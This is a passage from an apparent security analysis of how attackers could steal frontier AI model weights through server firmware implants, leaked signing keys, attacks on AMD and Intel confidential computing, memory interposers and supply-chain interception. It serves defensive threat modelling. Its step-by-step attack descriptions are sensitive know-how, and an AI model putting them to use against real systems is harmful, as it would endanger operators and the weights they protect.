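AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious this is. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the initial attack is impossible on firmware that includes the 2021 fix. AMD told the researchers that no action was necessary on the extraction of the secret, because it depends on the initial attack. Shen and Qin reply that Milan does not prevent an attacker from reinstalling firmware from before the fix. They are right about any server whose flash chip the attacker can write to. AMD's argument holds only if something else, such as a separate root-of-trust chip, prevents the attacker from rewriting the flash.

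The attack does not carry over directly to AMD's later generations, which also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, or to the DGX B300, which uses Intel processors. But rollback flaws keep appearing. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-52536* (2026) describes one that could let a privileged attacker downgrade the firmware behind AMD's confidential computing on several server generations, including the 9005 series.

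### Leaked and shared keys

Even a perfect signature check cannot stop an attacker who has the signing key. *PKfail* (2024) is a talk that covers a key-management failure of the same name, which Binarly disclosed that year. American Megatrends had included a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its UEFI firmware for manufacturers to replace. Many manufacturers shipped products with the test key anyway, and its private half leaked.

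The leaked key was a Platform Key, the highest key in Secure Boot. Its holder can authorise changes to the keys below it, which control the lists of trusted and banned startup software. An attacker with the key and administrator rights on an affected machine could add a certificate to the trusted list and sign a bootkit with it. Secure Boot would stay on and accept the bootkit. A hardware root of trust would not stop this attack, because it checks the firmware code, which the attacker has not changed.

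Binarly then found a test key closer to the hardware, in the chain that checks Supermicro's BMC firmware at startup. Supermicro rejected the report, arguing among other things that additional checks use its production keys. Ivanov answered that those checks had now failed too, so every step needs to be secure. In September 2025, the latest X13SEM-F firmware still used test keys.

A leaked key can be hard to replace. If its hash is stored in fuses or fixed code, the manufacturer cannot simply send out a new key unless it built in spare keys or a way to revoke the old one. Regenscheid notes that a device with changeable keys can recover from a leak, but that attackers may find its keys easier to tamper with.

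### Taking over firmware after it passes

A root of trust checks firmware before it runs but usually doesn't monitor it afterwards. Signed firmware can still contain flaws, because a signature proves who released the code, not that the code is well written. There is also a lot of code in which to find flaws. In a 2026 talk, Matrosov and Pagani put a typical BMC's software at 8.9 million lines of C code, compared with 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel.

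GIGABYTE, a maker of motherboards and servers, describes a flaw similar to the one in the UEFI shell on Cisco's servers. An attacker with root access to the host could change the stored startup settings so that a shell left in the firmware runs at the next boot. The attacker could then use the shell to disable Secure Boot's checks in memory and load a bootkit, while all the firmware code on the flash chip would still be validly signed.

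The root of trust can itself be vulnerable while the server is running. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that some EPYC processors failed to lock certain hardware registers. A local administrator could use these registers to reach the processor's internal control network and possibly run code on the AMD Secure Processor.

An attack on running firmware ends when the server restarts, unless the attacker has left something that repeats it. Both the changed setting in GIGABYTE's case and the startup configuration file that Moore planted on Supermicro's BMCs can repeat an attack. Full measurements would reveal the changed setting, but measured boot on the host does not normally cover files inside the BMC.

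### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All these designs assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. That assumption became less certain on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

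The statement names no algorithm. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, neither company will publish its methods. The effect on firmware signatures is therefore unknown, although there are some hints:

- An NSA notice issued that week tells organisations to record which signature algorithms they use and to look for several in particular, including most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm's absence from the NSA's recommended list does not mean that it is insecure.
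- Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, relays a report from Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a reliable source that the widely used curve P-256 was broken. This is second-hand and unconfirmed.

The consequences of a weakness depend on which signature algorithm it affects, because servers use more than one. Supermicro's BMC updates and AMD's Milan firmware carry RSA signatures, while AMD's attestation reports use elliptic curves. A weakness in AMD's curve might let an attacker forge attestation reports but not those firmware images. If RSA were weak at the key sizes in use, an attacker could sign malicious firmware that passes every check. The attacker would not need to steal a key, because the public key needed for the attack is in every server or update.

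Manufacturers can change a signature algorithm in ordinary software within weeks, but code built into silicon can verify only the types of signature it was designed to support, so a new algorithm may require a new chip. Where an update can add the algorithm, operators need to install it before attackers can forge the old signatures. After that, a forged update would pass the same check as a genuine one.

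Replacement hardware has only begun to appear. In September 2026, Altera released the first general-purpose family of FPGAs with post-quantum signatures in the hardware root of trust, according to *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026). FPGAs are reprogrammable chips, and some manufacturers use them as separate roots of trust. *Post-quantum cryptography* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Dell executives had already warned in October that the root of trust must change before attackers with quantum computers can forge firmware signatures. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the NSA's top priorities. Ishikiriyama's employer, wolfSSL, sells cryptographic software for this purpose, but the priority makes sense given how long servers stay in use.

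### What an attacker can still do

On a server with a sound root of trust, the attacker's options differ greatly in difficulty:

| Attack | Effect of the root of trust |
|---|---|
| Running unsigned code in place of covered UEFI or BMC firmware | Practically impossible |
| Running it through a flaw in the check, an old signed version or a stolen key | Possible but costly, and often specific to one server model |
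| Hiding in a component that the root of trust does not cover | None |
| Changing stored settings, such as turning Secure Boot off | Usually none, though attestation can reveal the change |
| Persisting in a configuration file or the initrd | None, unless later checks cover the file |
| Exploiting signed firmware while it runs | None until the next restart |

The protection in the first row would have stopped implants such as LoJax and MoonBounce. It also rules out the simplest option for weaker attackers, which is to adapt a published bootkit and write it to flash. A criminal group (OC3) would probably then give up on firmware and look for an easier way in.

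Hardware roots of trust would do less to discourage a standard state operation (OC4). Two academics, Shen and Qin, needed only software for their attacks on Milan, and Binarly's researchers bypassed two successive Supermicro fixes. A hundred people with a year could probably find a comparable flaw in at least one of the checks on a chosen server, though success against any particular check is far from certain. A well-designed separate chip with little code and enforced minimum firmware versions would be a much harder target than Supermicro's upload check.

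Such a team might not need to defeat the check. The group behind RayInitiator persisted on newer Cisco firewalls through a configuration file, and a GPU server has several places where an attacker could do something similar. Operators can inspect or reset files and settings more easily than firmware, so forcing an attacker to rely on them still helps the defender. It helps less if nobody compares the settings with their expected values or rebuilds the files from a trusted copy.

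## Whether control of firmware gives access to the weights

An attacker who controls the host of an ordinary GPU server can easily obtain the weights in usable form, because the host decrypts them and passes them to the GPUs. Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from the host's firmware, operating system and administrators.

### Where the weights are unencrypted

On an ordinary server, the weights follow this path:

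1. **Storage.** The weights are files on the server's drives or on a storage system that many servers share. A careful operator encrypts them.
2. **Host memory.** A program on the host obtains the decryption key and loads the decrypted weights into memory.
3. **The link to the GPUs.** The program copies the weights over PCIe, the connection between a server's processors and its cards. This traffic is normally unencrypted.
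4. **GPU memory.** Each GPU keeps its share of the weights in its own memory and reads them whenever it runs the model.

The weights are unencrypted from the moment they enter host memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain that data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on it. Encryption alone therefore cannot protect a running model, and the hardware has to block access to that memory.

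Encrypted storage protects against someone who steals a drive or copies the files without the key. It does little against an attacker on the host, which needs the key to load the model. With confidential computing off, the attacker's access depends on the foothold:

| Where the weights are | Root access to Linux | UEFI implant | BMC implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Files and key | A key that the host uses during startup; the rest through Linux | Through Linux |
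| Host memory | Everything | Through Linux, or through System Management Mode on machines that do not isolate it | By DMA on some hardware, otherwise through Linux |
| PCIe link | The data before it leaves | Through Linux | Through Linux |
| GPU memory | Everything | Through Linux | GPU settings and firmware updates; the contents through Linux |

An attacker with root access to Linux can reach the weights at every point. Gu and colleagues note that host administrators can normally read and change GPU memory through an address range that each GPU opens to the processors. The attacker may not need to read GPU memory, since a program with root access can load the model's files just as the legitimate software does.

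UEFI and BMC implants mostly get the weights by taking over Linux first. Once an implant controls Linux on a server without confidential computing, it can almost certainly read the weights. This is harder for an implant that can read only host memory, because the software may delete the weights from there after loading them onto the GPUs, in which case the implant has to be active during loading or wait for the next restart.

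### Whether one server holds a full copy

At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model (1,000 gigabytes) is too large for the server that Gu and colleagues tested, whose eight H100 GPUs have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The newer DGX B300 has 2,304 gigabytes of GPU memory:

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | DGX B300 (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
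| 2 | 2,000 GB | Four servers needed | Fits, 304 GB left |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | Two servers needed | Fits, 1,304 GB left |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | Fits, 140 GB left | Fits, 1,804 GB left |

At one byte per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model split across the eight GPUs of a B300 server takes up 125 gigabytes on each GPU, leaving more than half the memory free for users' requests. Compromising one B300 server can therefore give an attacker the whole model. The same model would have needed two H100 servers, so newer hardware has made this problem worse. A popular model also runs on many servers, and if each holds a full copy, the attacker can choose the least protected one.

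Training needs far more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A trillion parameters would therefore take 16 terabytes, which would fill at least seven B300 servers, not counting working data. Large training runs split the weights among many more servers than that. If 100 servers each held an equal share, a server with an implant would hold 1 percent of the model.

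The implant may have access to more of the weights than that share. In some training setups, each server always works on the same layers of the model, so the implant can read only those. In others, the servers store separate shares but collect each layer from one another just before using it. All the weights then pass through every server during each training step, and an implant could save them layer by layer. Training software also regularly writes complete copies of the model to storage in case of a crash. If a training server is allowed to read those copies, an attacker on it can copy the weights from storage without accessing the GPUs.

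### How confidential computing works on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it in its Blackwell GPUs, which include the B300. It requires a similar feature in the host's processors, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These features create a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can start and stop it but should not be able to read its data.

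Gu and colleagues traced most of the following sequence on an H100. An owner of weights would use this sequence through the key release in step 5.

1. The processor records a hash of the virtual machine's initial software and gives the machine its own memory encryption key.
2. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware. It then agrees on a secret with the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine, and both derive encryption keys from it.
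3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its memory and control registers.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report. The virtual machine checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and that the 64 measurements in the report match reference values.
5. The virtual machine sends evidence about itself and the GPU to a key server that belongs to the weights' owner. The server releases the decryption key only if both have the expected software and firmware.
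6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its protected memory.

A host administrator sees only encrypted data in storage, in the virtual machine's memory and on the PCIe link. The key server becomes a valuable target because an attacker who controls it can send the key anywhere.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the boot firmware, System Management Mode, the host's operating system and the hypervisor. That attacker may also change GPU settings through the BMC or try to install different GPU firmware. In theory, the design should withstand nearly any implant in UEFI or the BMC.

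Tests of the GPU's barrier against the host were encouraging. Gu and colleagues read through the H100's 16-megabyte register area four bytes at a time. The share of positions that returned data fell from 7.94 percent with confidential computing off to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these 1,042 do, so outsiders cannot rule out that some are useful to an attacker.

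The analysis also found leaks in how the virtual machine and the GPU communicate, though none of them exposed weights. The contents of commands were encrypted but their headers were not. An attacker on the host could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to drop, repeat or reorder commands. Transfer times also revealed the size of some transfers.

Gu and colleagues could say least about the path that carries the weights. Weights reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the weights, but they rated the security of this path as unknown.

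Their tests also used one GPU at a time, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs several. On Hopper, a multi-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, because encrypting it would slow the system down. To read that traffic, an attacker would have to tap the links or control the switches between the GPUs, which is much harder than reading host memory. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt these links.

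### Which implants it stops

Confidential computing protects the weights from components that its designers left untrusted. It cannot protect them from an implant in a component that it relies on:

| Location of the implant | What the design promises | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI | No access to the weights | Access to protected memory on an AMD server, with control of the hypervisor as well |
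| BMC | No access | DMA should yield only encrypted data, but some BMCs can rewrite UEFI |
| Host's Linux system or hypervisor | No access | Access to protected memory on AMD servers |
| The processor's own security firmware | No protection | Shen and Qin ran their own code there on AMD's Milan processors |
| GPU firmware | No protection | Gu and colleagues did not try to defeat its signature check |
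| Inside the confidential virtual machine | No protection | An implant there has the same access as the model's own software |

An implant in GPU firmware would be ideal for stealing the weights, since this firmware can directly access them unencrypted, but the attacker would first have to get past NVIDIA's signature check.

A series of attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP has shown that the promise about UEFI does not always hold. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, used modified UEFI firmware and a malicious hypervisor to break into confidential virtual machines. The attack is aimed at a table in memory that records who may access each page of memory. AMD's security processor fills in this table during startup:

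1. The modified UEFI changes the rules that route data to devices such as network cards.
2. The hardware applies these rules before it applies the rules for main memory. The security processor's writes to the table therefore go astray.
3. The table is left without its proper protections, and the security processor does not notice.
4. The hypervisor turns on a debugging mode for the victim's virtual machine, which allows it to read and change the machine's memory.

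AMD's design treats UEFI as untrusted and does not verify it. On the researchers' motherboard, SEV-SNP still started normally after they replaced one UEFI module. A UEFI implant could probably supply everything the attack needs, because it can also take over the host's Linux system and with it the hypervisor.

After AMD issued a fix, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers found a separate flaw with much the same effect. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how the attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card because it could return the values the security processor apparently reads back as a check. A GPU server has plenty of suitable devices. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor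 tested, a recent EPYC 9135.

Mior also undermines the release of keys after attestation. The team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. A key server that accepted such a report would send the weights' decryption key to the attacker, who would not need to break into a running virtual machine.

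A hardware root of trust that covers UEFI would make both attacks much harder. Other attacks need no change to UEFI:

- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, showed that the hypervisor alone can redirect the security processor's memory accesses.
- XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes a way for a hypervisor to give the security processor an outdated view of memory, which again leads to full access to a virtual machine.
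- *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that the processor leaves in its cache.

Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used Skyfall to extract a disk encryption key from a test virtual machine. Such a key is only a few dozen bytes long, but it would be enough to unlock the model weights, because a host administrator can already copy them in encrypted form. According to The Hacker News, the test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had changed the virtual machine to pause while the key was exposed. They say an attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the machine's instructions until the key appears.

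These flaws can be fixed, but operators may wait months for the updates. AMD's first updates for Mior and Skyfall date from 12 August 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Each maker then has to release its own update.

The DGX B300 uses Intel processors, and none of these five attacks has been shown to work on them. That is only modest evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's check for the same weakness, but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented. That obstacle might not stop a state with years to work and access to confidential documents. Gu and colleagues also cite several earlier attacks on Intel's TDX.

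Even so, confidential computing makes stealing the weights much harder. Root access to the host is no longer enough, because the attacker also needs an exploitable flaw in the server's generation of processor, and an update may remove that flaw before the operation is finished. These obstacles would probably defeat a criminal group (OC3). A standard state operation (OC4) could plausibly find such a flaw on an AMD server, since small academic teams found several within about a year.

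### What physical attacks add

Since 2025, researchers have also broken confidential computing with cheap devices called interposers, which fit between a memory module and its slot. An interposer can record or interfere with data passing between the processor and memory.

| Attack | Published | Type of memory | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4, the older type | Redirects accesses to encrypted memory |
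| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5, the current type | Records encrypted data and uses it to work out secret keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new |

TEE.fail matters most for GPUs. It extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes its finding that these keys let an attacker run AI workloads without any of the promised protections. A flaw in the host's processor affects the GPU because the confidential virtual machine vouches for NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three server generations as affected, up to Xeon 6, the family used in the DGX B300.

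An attacker with a stolen attestation key may not need to enter the developer's data centre. A state could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its key in a laboratory and use the key to sign false reports. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine processor, it will send the decryption key to a machine the attacker controls. A developer can prevent this by accepting only processors it has recorded as its own, so that the attacker needs access to one of them.

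*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires brief physical access to the target to install a device built from $159 worth of parts. The researchers say installation takes minutes, after which the attack runs entirely in software. On Intel's TDX in its default mode, the attacker can corrupt the setting that keeps a virtual machine out of debugging mode. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, so three attempts give an 87.5 percent chance if they are independent. The host can then read the machine's memory and restore the original setting. A stronger mode of TDX blocks this, but the attacker can still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine.

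Interposers and firmware implants complement each other. DDRop assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating system kernel. A firmware implant could provide that control for years after a single visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data centre insiders and tampering during delivery among the ways to install an interposer. KU Leuven (2025) makes the same point about Battering RAM and mentions the kind of state surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. The NSA's IRONCHEF had already combined a BIOS implant with hardware added to intercepted servers.

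The manufacturers reply that these attacks are outside what they promised. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, a limit AMD had already documented. The limit is reasonable for many customers, who worry mainly about a remote intruder or a curious administrator, and stronger protection involves trade-offs. For example, the current memory encryption does not prove that data is up to date, because its designers had to make it work for very large memories.

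NVIDIA's position is stronger for the GPU itself. The GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to open the package, which is likely to destroy the chip. The host's memory modules are the weak point, because anyone with access to the open server can remove them.

These limits are less reasonable for a developer that fears an OC5 operation. Such an operation can recruit technicians and intercept deliveries, so the developer has to supplement the chips' protections with its own guards, inspections and secure shipping.

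### Accelerators that shut out the host

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, criticises NVIDIA's design on similar grounds. It says that on Blackwell, the isolation of GPU memory and the verification of code depend on the host processor's confidential computing, and that the GPU does not control them itself. It also objects that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

The GPU's own hardware blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory, which qualifies the SL5 Standard's criticism of the isolation. But the criticism is right about theft, because the software in the confidential virtual machine holds the encryption keys and is allowed to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into that virtual machine can therefore instruct the GPU to hand over the weights. Gu and colleagues also conclude that a compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

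It therefore requires AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to protect the weights even when the whole host is compromised:

- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host cannot override this with any level of privilege.
- The accelerator keeps its identity and decryption keys in storage that the host cannot read.
- Weights arrive encrypted from their origin. The accelerator shuts out the host before decrypting them, and encrypts any results before letting the host back in.
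- Accelerators encrypt the traffic between them.
- The accelerator runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a workload.

Under these rules, a UEFI or BMC implant that took complete control of Linux could still read only encrypted weights. Interposers on the host's memory couldn't read the decrypted weights either, because the host would never hold them or their key.

Blocking direct access would not be enough, however, because the host still sends the accelerator its commands. Suppose one approved operation copies data within the accelerator's memory and another sends results to the host. A malicious host could use the first to copy weights into the area for results and the second to send them out. The SL5 Standard calls this a composition attack and suggests two defences. The accelerator's firmware can accept operations only in an approved order, or developers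 can merge many operations into a few larger ones and verify that these leak nothing.

The SL5 Standard's main example of such a design is *Ascend-CC* (Dhar et al., 2024), a research prototype built on the Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei. The design excludes the host processor from the trusted components. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, encrypts and decrypts data itself, and attests to the sequence of tasks it runs. Dhar and colleagues tested the design on generative AI models and concluded that it is practical.

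The prototype shows that a host-independent design is possible, but not that it is practical for a frontier cluster with thousands of accelerators. Its security also depends on the accelerator, so an implant in the accelerator's firmware or a flaw in the code that checks the order of tasks would defeat it. The design is still an improvement, because it relies on far less software and firmware than a host contains.

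Developers cannot add most of these features themselves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that buyers have to influence chipmakers while a chip is still being designed. They list as open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether checks on the order of operations are feasible for training and for research into a model's inner workings. Both activities involve more varied code than serving a finished model.

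### Whether frontier developers use it

Confidential computing for AI is in use. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp, among the deployed systems affected by a newly found weakness. Private Processing is meant to keep users' messages hidden from Meta. It is therefore evidence that a large AI developer can run confidential computing as a service, but not that the developer uses it to protect its most valuable weights.

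A client that connects to a confidential virtual machine checks the machine's attestation, but an attacker can divert the connection so that the client verifies a genuine machine and then encrypts its data for a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key server with the same flaw could verify a genuine machine and then send the key that decrypts the weights to a compromised one.

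It is unclear whether any frontier developer uses confidential computing to protect the weights of its most capable models. The technology suits serving a finished model better than training one, because during serving the weights stay on a few GPUs and the virtual machine has to encrypt them only once, when loading them. Training constantly moves weights and corrections between GPUs, and NVIDIA left the links between Hopper GPUs unencrypted for speed. A developer that protected only its inference servers would still leave a full copy of the weights exposed to an implant in the training cluster that produced them.

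## Whether a state would choose firmware over easier ways to steal weights

A state that has built a working firmware implant still has to get it into the cluster that holds the weights. The main reason to doubt that a state would use firmware is that some ways of installing the implant require access that would already let the attacker copy the weights.

### From a compromised host or the management network

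An attacker can most easily install an implant on a server they have already broken into, since root access to the host is often enough to write to the UEFI flash chip or the BMC.

If that server holds the weights, the attacker can copy them immediately, and the implant adds only a way to get back in later. An implant is more useful on a server that doesn't hold the weights yet, such as a test machine. There the attacker can wait for the weights to be loaded, or try to reach other servers through the management network.

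An attacker who is already on the management network can attack the BMCs directly. Few BMCs are open to attack from outside. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* reports that Eclypsium found over 1,000 servers on the internet that were potentially exposed to the AMI login bypass, which attackers later exploited. A frontier developer's cluster is unlikely to be among them, so the attacker would normally need a foothold inside the developer's network first.

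### Rented servers and the Cloudborne test

Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, known as bare metal, and give each customer full control of the machine. When the customer leaves, the company wipes the disks and rents the server to someone else. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that a server could pass through dozens of these temporary owners. Eclypsium tested whether one of them could leave something behind for the next, and named the problem Cloudborne:

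1. The researchers rented a Supermicro server from SoftLayer, a provider that IBM had bought, and noted its serial numbers.
2. They added a BMC account and installed BMC firmware in which they had changed a single harmless bit.
3. They returned the server and later rented the same one again.
4. The extra account was gone, but the altered firmware was still there.

IBM confirmed that a customer could overwrite the BMC's firmware and use it to attack the next user, in a notice that appears in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019). IBM rated the severity as low, partly because a BMC has little memory and processing power. That argument is weak, since Synacktiv needed only a BMC to insert code into a running Linux kernel.

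IBM said it would reinstall the BMC firmware on every server before renting it out again. But Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium claimed to still have unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud after the reported reinstallation. MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* reports that HD Moore found another provider that also failed to detect and replace modified firmware. Moore called renting a bare-metal server with an active BMC "ridiculously dangerous".

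This method is cheap, but the attacker can't choose who gets the server next. Suppose an attacker rents 20 eight-GPU servers for a day. At $3 per GPU per hour, that costs about $11,500. If an AI developer later rents 5 percent of the provider's servers, chosen at random, the chance that it receives at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The implants would also have to survive the provider's cleaning and any hardware root of trust, and the developer would have to put valuable weights on an infected machine. Frontier developers tend to build large clusters of new hardware or lease them for years, so their main training servers probably have no previous tenants. Extra servers that a research team rents for a few weeks are more exposed, especially if someone copies a large model onto them.

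### Insiders and technicians

An engineer with permission to read the weights could steal them without a firmware implant. A technician usually lacks that permission but has physical access to the hardware, and an implant installed during one maintenance visit could provide years of access.

Hardware failures give technicians many reasons to be near the servers. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and attributed more than three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. During a repair, a technician could swap the DGX B300's replaceable BMC module for one that an intelligence service had prepared. The firmware on the new module would still have to pass any check by a root of trust.

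States have gone to great lengths to get this kind of access. RAND cites Yahoo News reporting on Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers allegedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, and the mechanic delivered the malware on a USB device. The attackers had already broken into five suppliers. The target was disconnected from the internet, as a developer's most sensitive cluster might be. Criminals have used similar methods with much smaller budgets. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes.

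### Interception during shipping

An internal NSA report from June 2010 describes how the agency intercepted hardware on its way to buyers. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the report, which Edward Snowden had leaked, in May 2014. According to the report, NSA staff redirected shipments of servers, routers and other network devices to a secret location, installed implants called beacons, repackaged the devices and sent them on. In one case, a beacon contacted the NSA several months later and gave it access to the device and the surrounding network. An accompanying photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box.

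John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, complained to President Obama. The company later offered to ship sensitive customers' equipment to decoy addresses, so that an interceptor would not know which boxes to open.

An attacker who intercepts a server in transit can install an implant for stealing weights before the developer has set up any monitoring, and doesn't need a flaw in the developer's software. The attacker also knows roughly where the machine is going, which they might not know if they added the implant at the factory.

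A state's access to the hardware depends on geography. The United States could intercept goods that pass through its territory far more easily than China could intercept a lorry between an American assembler and an American data centre. China has better opportunities where its own factories supply circuit boards, power supplies or other parts. A developer's own government is in the best position. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services conduct cyber or physical operations domestically.

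### Tampering at the factory and the Bloomberg dispute

The best-documented case of a state corrupting a manufacturer is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened the encryption in the machines it sold, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. The case shows that states will make very long-term investments in a supplier, although owning a supplier differs from secretly tampering with another company's products.

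Bloomberg reported a case of the latter in October 2018. Citing 17 mostly unnamed sources, it wrote that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors in China to add a chip the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards. According to the article, the chip was meant to manipulate the BMC, and the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

The companies and several agencies contradicted the story:

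| Who | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple | Denied finding malicious chips in its servers; its chief executive called for a retraction |
| Amazon | Denied finding modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards |
| Supermicro | Denied the report; an outside investigation firm that it hired tested motherboards and found no malicious hardware |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Had no reason to doubt the companies' statements |
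| Britain's NCSC | Had no reason to doubt the assessments by Apple and Amazon |

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in February 2021 that relied less on the chip. Among other things, it described malicious code that US investigators had reportedly found in the BIOS of Supermicro servers at the Pentagon in 2010. Supermicro rejected that article too, and the NSA said it could not confirm the events.

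The claim about the chips is probably wrong, at least as Bloomberg published it. More than eight years later, nobody has publicly produced an altered board. If almost 30 companies had received such boards, and each had even a 10 percent chance of eventually producing public evidence, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent. That chance would be higher if the same government had asked all the companies to keep quiet. But Apple and Amazon issued detailed denials rather than declining to comment, which would have been risky if the story were true.

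In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the technique is feasible by demonstrating how a small device on the line between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip could alter the firmware as the BMC read it. But a state might not need extra hardware, because Binarly bypassed Supermicro's update checks and altered the BMC with software alone. Malicious firmware also adds nothing to the board that an inspector could see. The 2021 account is therefore more plausible than the 2018 one, but it is no better proven.

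### Feasibility ratings by type of attacker

RAND asked experts to rate how likely a single operation from each attacker category is to succeed with each of its 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Firmware implants are not one of the vectors, but several others overlap with them:

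| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest to firmware and supply chains** | | | | | |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Intentional compromise of the machine learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Secret material that undermines a protocol, including firmware-signing keys | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
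| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Alternatives** | | | | | |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual unknown flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
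| Placing a candidate in the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The top score for services and equipment means that a state can almost always exploit some supplier. The category runs from GPUs and security keys to printers and office software, and one of its examples is the theft of financial data from the American retailer Target through a ventilation contractor. The score therefore doesn't mean that a state operation has an 80 percent chance of planting firmware in a GPU server.

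The row on signing keys better fits a server that verifies its firmware. It puts the chance of stealing a key at 20 to 40 percent for OC4 and 40 to 60 percent for OC5. An attacker can also look for a flaw in the check or a part that the check doesn't cover, so the overall chance of placing an implant is probably higher.

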